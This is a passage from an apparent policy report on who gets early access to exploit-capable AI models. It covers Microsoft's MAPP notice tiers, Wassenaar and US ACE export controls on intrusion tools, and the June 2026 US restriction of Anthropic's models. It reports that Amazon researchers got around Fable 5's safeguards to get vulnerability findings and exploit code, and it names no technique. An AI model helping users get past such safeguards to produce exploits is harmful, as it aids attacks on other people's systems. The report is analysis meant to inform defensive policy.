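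The present FAQ from Microsoft describes four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Intended members |
|---|---|---|
| MAPP Entry | 6 hours; general information and no proof of concept | Companies under mandatory disclosure laws or policies |
| MAPP Entry+ | 24 hours | Other companies at the starting level |
| MAPP ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections well |
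| MAPP Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

The FAQ is inconsistent about where new members start. Its table puts all of them in Entry and reserves Entry+ for companies with a proven record. The text below the table makes Entry+ the starting tier for every new member not subject to a disclosure law. A new Canadian member could therefore expect either six or 24 hours' notice. Part of the table may be left over from the older FAQ, in which all new members started in a tier called Entry but got 24 hours' notice.

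The six-hour figure is also in some doubt. In August 2025 Windows Central reported that the affected companies would get a general written description at the same time as the patches. Either Microsoft later relaxed the rule slightly, or the report was imprecise.

Applicants must now disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties and show that they can protect Microsoft's data before release. Members must send Microsoft reports 10 and 30 days after each Patch Tuesday, and Microsoft can suspend or expel those that don't meet the programme's minimum objectives.

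### What the new design fixes

The strongest feature of the new tiers is that they limit what a member can leak, so Microsoft doesn't have to prove who leaked. It never publicly established who leaked in 2021 or 2025, if anyone did, and a rule that required proof would have left both groups of suspects in the programme. If the 2025 leak came from the upper tiers, as the dates suggest, a Chinese company could no longer cause one like it.

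A leak six hours before a patch's release also does much less harm than one two weeks before. Many machines stay unpatched for days after a release anyway, and for about a week even with Microsoft's fast Autopatch service. Six hours adds less than 4% to that week, whereas two weeks would triple the time attackers have.

Six hours' notice may still be enough time to write an exploit, since Mythos Preview took less than an hour to write its first one for Firefox. But it had the public code changes to work from. A general description of a Windows flaw gives a model much less information, so withholding the proof of concept probably matters about as much as shortening the notice.

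This makes defenders' work harder. Patch Tuesday releases normally come out at 10 a.m. Pacific time, so a company in Beijing would get its notice at seven or eight in the evening and have until the middle of the night to write protections, with no proof of concept to test them against. The work is also growing. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) told customers to expect larger releases for some time, partly because more people are using AI to look for flaws. A notice period just long enough to write protections for 60 flaws would be too short for 200.

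### What it leaves open

The rule depends on disclosure laws, which are not quite the right test for MAPP members. China's regulation requires companies to report flaws in their own products. An antivirus company doesn't make Windows, so on a plain reading it needn't report what Microsoft tells it. A technical support unit's agreement with the intelligence service is a more direct danger, but it is a voluntary contract rather than a law. Microsoft asks applicants about "any obligations" to report to third parties, which should cover such an agreement. It is less clear whether the agreement alone would put a company in the lowest tier. The FAQ describes that tier as being for companies under disclosure laws or policies, but it also bars any company with a mandatory disclosure obligation from the higher tiers, and that wording could cover a contract.

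The rule could also apply to too many companies if read literally. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a mandatory disclosure law too, and MAPP's members include European companies such as Bitdefender. Microsoft presumably doesn't mean to restrict them to six hours, but the FAQ doesn't distinguish between a broad law like China's and a narrow one like the EU's.

Informal pressure remains a problem, and not only in China. In 2021 MAPP had members in Russia. Russian law requires some operators to report incidents but not every vulnerability, so if Russian companies are still members, they might qualify for 24 hours' notice or even five days. A former member told Bloomberg that many participants were presumed to have at least informal ties to their country's security services.

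The tiers also do nothing about leaks from the most trusted members, who receive the most information for the longest time. A bribed employee or an intruder at a Validate partner could cause another leak like the one in 2025, whatever the partner's nationality. Microsoft has reportedly used hidden markers to trace leaks, but they help only if someone finds the leaked copy. If the SharePoint details escaped through Microsoft's own engineers, changing the rules for partners did not address the cause of that leak.

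An AI developer can copy only part of this design. Microsoft can shorten a partner's notice because it already has the patch and decides when to release it. A partner with a strong model finds flaws that have no patch, and it knows about them before the developer or the software's maker does. Giving such a partner access six hours before everyone else would be pointless. An AI developer can still follow Microsoft in withholding the most dangerous material from companies it can't fully trust. It could let such a company scan the company's own code for flaws while the model refuses to write exploits.

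## Whom do export controls trust with hacking tools?

Microsoft made its own rules about which foreign companies to warn early. Companies that sell hacking tools abroad must also follow government export controls, which determine which foreign buyers need a licence. These controls sort buyers quite differently from the AI developers' programmes. Under the current US rule, a state-owned bank in China can receive a commercial attack tool without a licence, but Taiwan's state-owned power company needs one.

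### What the 2013 controls cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) whose export they will control. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, listed 42 participants in June 2025, including Russia and India but not China or Israel. Changes to the lists need consensus, and each state then writes them into its own law.

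In December 2013 the participants added controls related to "intrusion software", which France and the United Kingdom had proposed, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. The participants had commercial spyware in mind. Access Now, a digital rights group, gives the examples of FinFisher and Hacking Team, which both sold programs that secretly take data from a computer or phone.

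To count as intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also take or change data, or divert another program from its normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit that breaks through a browser's protections and runs the attacker's code therefore counts as intrusion software, but a proof of concept that only crashes the browser doesn't.

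The controls don't cover intrusion software itself. John King, a British export control official, gave two reasons in a presentation included in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each piece of intrusion software is different, and any infected device could be an export violation. If the controls covered it, a tourist who flew home with spyware on their phone might unknowingly break the law.

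The controls instead cover the systems and software that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology (mostly technical know-how) for developing it. Suppose a company sells spyware to a foreign police force. It would not need a licence for the program installed on a suspect's phone, but it would need one for the console an officer uses to run that program and for the server that infects the phone. It would also need a licence to teach the police how to write such a program.

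King listed penetration-testing software among the controlled items, but not malware samples, bug bounty reports or open-source testing tools. Leaving out open-source tools created a large gap, because attackers can download them too. But controlling them would have been nearly hopeless, since anyone can copy published code.

### The 2015 proposal and the objections to it

Security researchers Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued early on, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, that the definition of intrusion software covered techniques that ordinary software routinely uses. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, changes how other programs run so that engineers can monitor, debug or patch them. This example seems overstated, because the definition also requires software to be designed to evade detection or defeat protections.

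Bratus and colleagues made a stronger argument about automatic exploit generation. Researchers were building tools that write exploits automatically, to learn which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first. The controls cover these tools because they generate intrusion software, but don't cover the exploits the tools write. Bratus and colleagues pointed out that defenders need to exchange the tools and methods, and that being free to exchange only finished exploits doesn't help them much. They proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a device, since surveillance depends on that step.

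The US government first proposed a rule in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would have looked favourably on applications to export to US companies' subsidiaries in most countries, commercial partners in close allies, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. By default, they would have refused applications for any product with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an attacker's presence on a machine). They could also have demanded the source code.

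An American security company would have needed a licence to send its own testing tool to its London office. It might also have needed one to share the tool's source code with an Indian engineer in California. US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The bureau evidently expected this problem, because it asked companies how many such licences they would need.

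The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on the proposal, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said that the controls covered more than anyone intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the limits on technology could cripple research. The government concluded that the problem was in the international text, so it dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate.

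The participants published three changes in December 2017. They adopted the term "command and control", which describes attack tools more precisely, in place of vague wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software. They also excluded products that only provide basic software updates, and technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

The last change helped defenders most. It covers finding, reporting and analysing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, as long as the purpose is to fix it. A researcher in Texas can therefore explain to a software maker in Vietnam exactly how an exploit works. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), general research exchanges don't qualify if the recipient has no part in the fix, though they often involve nothing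 that needs a licence.

### License Exception ACE

The US rule that took effect in 2022 still requires a licence for these items, but it adds a broad exemption called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* gives the exemption's text as of August 2026.

An exporter first has to check whether the controls cover its product. They don't cover published software, exploits, or scanners that only find vulnerabilities. Many commercial testing tools use encryption and come under separate encryption rules, which have their own exception. Products for secretly intercepting communications can fall under a stricter control that applies worldwide.

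If the product is covered, the exporter has to look up the buyer's country. The US government sorts countries into groups, and Group D contains those it is wary of. D:1 is for national security concerns, D:2 for nuclear, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missiles, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* listed 47 places in Group D as of August 2026, including China and Russia but not India, Brazil, Kenya or any EU member.

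The regulation is hard to read because much of it is in the definitions. For an intrusion tool, it amounts to roughly these steps:

1. If the destination is Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, ACE is unavailable.
2. If the recipient is a bank or other financial firm, an insurer, a civilian medical institution or a subsidiary of a US company, go straight to step 5. The regulation calls these "favorable treatment" users.
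3. If the recipient is a government end user of a Group D country, the exporter needs a licence, apart from two narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident-response teams.
4. If the recipient is a private organization in a D:1 or D:5 country, the exporter needs a licence unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
5. If the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator, ACE is unavailable whoever the recipient is.

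A government end user is any national, regional or local body that provides a government function, or anyone acting on its behalf. The term also covers utilities, telecoms companies, transport companies and sellers of military goods if a government owns or runs them. Partial ownership is enough if the government holds at least 25% of the voting shares, directly or indirectly, or can appoint most of the board. According to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*, the bureau added the partial ownership test only in the final rule.

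ACE's restriction on private users in D:1 and D:5 countries doesn't apply to deemed exports, so a security company in California can share exploit-writing methods with a Chinese engineer on its staff. It can't use ACE to do this if the engineer is Iranian or is acting for the Chinese government.

An export that fails these steps can still go ahead if the exporter finds another exception or gets a licence. Officials decide licence applications case by case.

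### Four applicants

The table shows whether ACE would cover the sale of an attack tool to different buyers, assuming they test only systems they have permission to test.

| | India (not in Group D) | Taiwan (D:3) | China (D:1 and D:5, among others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power utility, 25% state-owned | Yes | No | No |
| Private security firm | Yes | Yes | Only for disclosure or incident response |
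| National incident-response team | Yes | Only for incidents, disclosure and investigations | No |

The rules treat the bank the same way everywhere, because the definition of a government end user excludes all banks, even those wholly owned by the state. The exemption for favoured users then lifts the restriction on private organizations in China as well.

The power utility is a government end user because the state's share is exactly 25%. If the state sold one share and didn't control the board, the Taiwanese utility would become a private company and pass. A Chinese utility would still fail, because it would be a private company in a D:1 country and utilities aren't on the favoured list. The exporter could tell either utility about a flaw in its systems and explain how an attack would work, since the exclusion for technology applies to governments too, but it couldn't send the attack software.

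A private security firm in Taiwan or Israel passes because neither is in D:1 or D:5. A similar firm in China could receive the tool to help fix a particular vulnerability, but not just to improve its skills, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs. A firm can also lose its private status because of its clients. One of the bureau's examples is a training event for a company in a D:1 country, with a few officials and their technical consultants also invited. The company's own staff can attend without a licence, but the consultants count as government end users because of their work for the government. By the same logic, a Chinese company that supplies vulnerabilities to the Ministry of State Security might also count as a government end user, though the FAQs don't discuss that arrangement.

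The regulation makes a special exception for only one of the applicants, the national incident-response team. The exception applies to teams in Group D places that are also in Group A:6, a list of destinations that get some favourable treatment. In 2021 these places were Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus. The Israeli and Taiwanese teams still need the exception, which covers only incidents, vulnerability disclosure, and investigations and prosecutions of incidents. If Israel's team wanted the tool to run routine test attacks on Israeli ministries, the exporter would probably need a licence.

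The Cypriot team no longer needs the exception. Cyprus was in Group D only because of a US arms embargo, which the State Department suspended for a year from October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) then removed Cyprus from the group. The suspension must be renewed each year, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus welcomes US renewal of arms embargo exemption* (2026) reports that it was last renewed in September. If it lapsed, Cyprus would return to Group D:5, its team would need the exception again, and its private security firms would face the same limits as China's.

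The United Arab Emirates left Group D on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) attributes this to the country's military cooperation, investment, export controls and role in AI and semiconductors. It mentions only in passing that the move would make more of the ACE licence exception available. As a result, a state-owned Emirati utility and the Emirati police can now get an attack tool without a licence, though neither had to change its security or conduct.

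A developer that used these groups to choose partners would therefore be relying on decisions about missiles, arms embargoes and chip sales. The groups are still useful for spotting when a licence might be necessary, but they are little help in judging whether a particular hospital or utility can keep a secret.

### Do the categories suit the protection of infrastructure?

The partners Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from sectors including power, water, healthcare and communications. ACE gives favourable treatment to only one of these four, healthcare. In many countries the government owns the power grid, the waterworks and much of the telephone network, and government-owned operators in Group D need a licence.

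This probably makes sense if the danger is spyware. A government that owns a telecoms company could use an attack tool on the company's own subscribers. Banks and hospitals have fewer such opportunities, and they clearly need testing tools because criminals attack them constantly.

The reasoning works less well for a programme whose purpose is to find and fix flaws. Taipower, Taiwan's state-owned power company, is an obvious target for Chinese hackers, and a successful attack could cut power to more than 20 million people. Yet Taipower fails at step 3, while a state-owned bank in Beijing passes every step, even though China's government could order the bank to hand over the tool as easily as Taiwan's could order Taipower to.

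China's disclosure law doesn't justify the distinction either, because it treats banks and power companies alike. The law is strictest with companies that make products, and ACE has no separate category for them.

An exporter can check the 25% threshold, at least where share registers are public. The threshold also counts indirect holdings, so it would catch a state that owns a utility through a holding company. But a government can control a utility with a smaller stake through licences and price rules, and a government with 30% may not interfere in how the utility is run. A developer could reasonably start asking questions at 25%, but a stake of that size would be a poor reason to refuse a utility that wants to scan its own control software.

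### The European Union's human-rights test

The EU implements the Wassenaar list through its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. A company needs authorization to export a listed intrusion tool from the EU, as it needs a licence to export one from the United States.

Article 5 of the regulation also covers products that aren't on the list, but only if they are specially designed for covert surveillance of people. An exporter needs authorization if its national authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. If the exporter discovers such a risk through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorization.

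ACE has no equivalent test, but its ban on unauthorized use excludes some of the same users, such as a ministry that wants to break into dissidents' phones. The American wording is broader in one respect, because it depends on permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. Read literally, it excludes a police force that hacks a suspect's phone with a valid warrant, even in a democracy. It also excludes an intelligence agency that attacks another country's servers, even if the attack involves no repression or human rights violation.

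The European test works better when a buyer has permission to do something harmful. A state-owned telecoms company administers its own network, so it could authorize an attack tool there and use it to identify protesters. The ACE test might not stop this, but the European test could if the product was designed for surveillance.

For early access, the two tests would work best together. A developer could require partners to attack only systems they have permission to test, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and also consider whether a partner has a record of repression. Article 5 would rarely apply, because Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber were not specially designed to watch people.

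### Have the controls reduced spyware sales?

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of individual cases. In 2016, Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general licence to export its spyware, so the company had to seek approval for each sale outside the EU. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Both cases show that the controls let governments act against the companies the controls originally targeted.

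They don't show that fewer people were spied on, because buyers could go to other suppliers, including NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware. Israel isn't in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It licenses spyware exports under its own law, but it approved sales to governments that used Pegasus on journalists and activists. A licensing system reduces abuse only if the officials who run it are willing to refuse licenses.

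The overall effect would be hard to measure, because the sales that the controls prevented are mostly secret and companies may never have applied for licenses for some of them. The US rule was also never likely to block much trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security looked at 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing categories that the rule amended. The 120 that went to D:1 or D:5 countries were worth less than $2 million, out of a total of $39 million. These categories include many products unrelated to hacking, so the trade in intrusion tools was presumably even smaller.

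### Does hosted access to a model fit at all?

Export controls developed around things that cross a border. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of a model hosted in the United States stay there, and only access to the capability crosses the border.

Until 2026, the US government held that remote access to software isn't an export. In its FAQs, the bureau told a penetration tester with foreign clients that running testing software from a server in the United States needs no licence. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took a similar view of cloud software, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a bill pending in Congress in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would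 give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it. The Commerce Department nevertheless issued a directive that month treating access to Anthropic's models as an export, an approach the law firm calls novel.

Even if access is an export, a general model may not be a controlled item. To be controlled, software must be specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. A model that can write exploits but also essays and tax advice doesn't easily fit that description. A specialized version like GPT-6 Cyber comes closer, because OpenAI adapted it to find and confirm exploitable flaws. It is arguably the automatic exploit generator that Bratus and colleagues worried about in 2014.

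Whether the model's output needs a licence is a separate question, and depends on what the partner requests. Suppose a Chinese phone maker has hosted access. A list of flaws in its phones needs no licence, and neither does a finished exploit, because the controls never covered exploits. Detailed instructions for developing exploits might need one, unless they help the company fix a particular flaw. A program for controlling hacked phones might also need one. A company selling a testing tool knows what it is exporting, but the model's developer can't know in advance which of these outputs the partner will request.

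Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build full exploits, but working exploits are the output that these categories most clearly leave uncontrolled. The 2013 negotiators had good reason to leave them out, because exploits were scarce, defenders needed to share them, and a spyware company's real product was the system around them. A model that can write an exploit in an hour for anyone with an account makes the first reason much weaker.

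The test for unauthorized use transfers much better to hosted AI models, because the developer can watch how a partner uses the model and cut off access if the partner attacks somebody else's network. An ordinary exporter has to judge the buyer's intentions before the sale and usually learns little afterwards.

Developers can't expect a better international list soon. The United States took more than eight years to turn the 2013 agreement into a working rule, while AI developers now measure their head start over attackers in months. Adding AI models to the Wassenaar list would also require Russia's consent.

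## How far can the US government overrule a developer?

The US government has cut off Anthropic's foreign partners within hours, though its legal authority to do so was doubtful. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone.

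### Objections to a wider Glasswing

The White House had already tried in the spring to influence Anthropic's choice of partners, apparently without a legal order. At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed giving Mythos to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to the original 50. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

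A month later Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed. Officials had probably dropped their objection by then, since the company was working closely with several agencies on an AI executive order that President Trump signed the same day. The reports don't identify the organizations officials objected to, so it isn't clear whether foreign ones worried them more.

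### June 2026, day by day

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

| Date | Event | Foreign partners |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners | No legal bar; Anthropic decides who gets Mythos 5 |
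| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national; Anthropic shuts off both models | Lose both models |
| 14 June | More than 80 security executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions | No change |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff negotiate at the Commerce Department | No change |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues the government | No change |
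| 26 June | Commerce lets the organizations on a list use Mythos 5 again | Still barred unless listed |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Legal bar ends; talks about Mythos 5 continue |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Regain Fable 5 |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the safeguards that worried the government. Anthropic's other models remained available, so Glasswing partners probably kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

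A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is true, access to a model can end within a week even when the government has approved it.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted the listed organizations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at a listed company in Chicago could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian engineer at a bank in Toronto could not. Two weeks earlier, their nationality had excluded both of them.

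The legal bar ended on 30 June, but foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that day that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to more domestic and international Glasswing partners. That coordination probably explains part of ENISA's wait, which lasted until September.

Lutnick also attached conditions to lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

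Anthropic also promised to join a clearinghouse, set up under the executive order, where government and industry work together on software vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether any partner's findings would go there. A European partner could reasonably ask whether its own would, since some US agencies use vulnerabilities for attacks.

### Why did Commerce act?

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He gave Anthropic no details, and people still disagree about what prompted the order.

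The best-documented trigger is a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he credited such work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department.

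Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but these claims are specific enough for Amazon or the government to check. The experts who signed the open letter also supported its position.

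Axios reported that part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that finding applies to the old safeguards too, the order is harder to justify.

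There is also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that officials supposedly feared an adversary would reverse-engineer the model or copy its abilities. The report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

A Chinese intrusion would explain why officials also restricted Mythos 5. That model was available only to selected partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to cut those partners off. But officials may have restricted both simply because they are the same underlying model, and one unnamed source is not enough to establish the reason.

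Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had then declared the company a supply-chain risk. It wasn't clear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The dispute may have made officials less patient, but two weeks later the government also held back an OpenAI model, though it had no such dispute with OpenAI.

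The Amazon report most likely set off the order. On the public evidence, it was a weak reason for one so broad.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, its way of privately telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular buyers in China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said they don't have to approve these letters, and the one to Anthropic had no interagency review.

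Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The regulation could justify keeping a model from a Russian agency, but it is a poor fit for keeping one from a Canadian hospital. According to Mayer Brown, no one had used these grounds before to restrict every foreign person.

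It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since Commerce had long held that remote use of software doesn't. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this in detail. A deemed export requires somebody to "release" technology or source code, and in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that merely being able to access technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or code. The order has a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights.

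Commerce's best counterargument rests on distillation, the training of a new model on many answers from an existing one. If foreign users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules expressly say that handing over that version isn't a deemed export. The comparison works well under the current rules, but Commerce could try to write different ones for AI models.

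Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating a model's individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. For a model that finds vulnerabilities, this seems more promising, because detailed instructions for developing exploits may already need a licence. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

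The customer who sued argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. The government's weak legal case didn't help Anthropic much, because the company faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying and 90 minutes was too little time to win a lawsuit.

The government used this power only to keep organizations out. The reported parts of the letters didn't require Anthropic to admit anyone it would have refused.

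### Controlling a capability or what it adds

Hoefer distinguishes two ways the government could decide whether a model needs controls. It could restrict a model because the model can do something dangerous, such as write exploits (a capability-based approach), or it could assess how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools (an incremental-risk approach).

The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about the Amazon report. Fable 5 found vulnerabilities and wrote exploit code, which is enough to justify a capability-based control. But if Kimi K2.7 could do the same, Chinese intelligence could do those tasks without Fable 5, so an incremental-risk test would not justify restricting the model.

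The incremental approach avoids burdening American companies and their allies for no benefit, but officials need deep, current knowledge of every competing model to apply it. A capability-based rule is much easier to administer. Hoefer's strongest argument for it is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. But almost every advanced model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, so the rule could cover nearly all of them.

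For access to vulnerability-finding models, the incremental test seems better, as long as officials apply it to the right thing. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report with what other models could do. This is a good test of that bypass, but it doesn't show how much the whole model would add without any safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The argument in favor of Fable 5 therefore supports restricting Mythos 5, at least for unvetted organizations.

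An incremental test would also be better for foreign partners over time, because the reason for restricting a model disappears once rival models catch up. A capability-based test would still allow the restriction because the model can still write exploits, so a Brazilian utility could continue to be denied access even after attackers had something better.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft an industry standard for judging how severe a bypass is. It would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could learn the technique. The Amazon finding would probably score low on at least the first two criteria. But the standard is voluntary, and the government hasn't agreed not to intervene when a score is low.

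### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

The executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to identify "trusted partners" for early access. The order stated that it didn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

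The framework wasn't ready when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners at first. OpenAI said it had told the government who they were, but Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved them. Only approval would have given officials a veto. Some foreign organizations may have been left out, since Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the group appeared to be a small set of US companies.

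OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The request had delayed the public release by about two weeks, though the administration published no order.

In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions about it that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that wants to give an allied country's cybersecurity agency early access needs to know whether the framework allows it, and so does the agency.

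Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to licensing, but companies that watched Anthropic lose its models know what may happen if they refuse. Kessler more or less confirmed this in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process.

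In an analysis of the executive order, Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. That may be right about a formal system, but if a company agrees to a government request, there is no mandate for a court to block.

"Licensing in practice" seems to fairly describe June and July, when officials decided who could use Mythos 5 and held back GPT-5.6. There is less evidence for later models, because outsiders can't see what the framework requires or whether anyone has refused to follow it. For now, a developer should assume that officials may want a say in which foreign partners get each major new model.

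### The November rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. This removed the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

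This changes little for partners with hosted access. It could matter if a developer wanted to install a model on a foreign partner's own machines, because the licence requirement tied to that classification no longer exists. But Commerce could still send the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which didn't depend on the classification.

The new rule also restricts remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to such companies. Commerce therefore controlled remote use by controlling the physical shipment of chips, which doesn't settle whether access to a model is itself an export.

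### What a dependent partner needs

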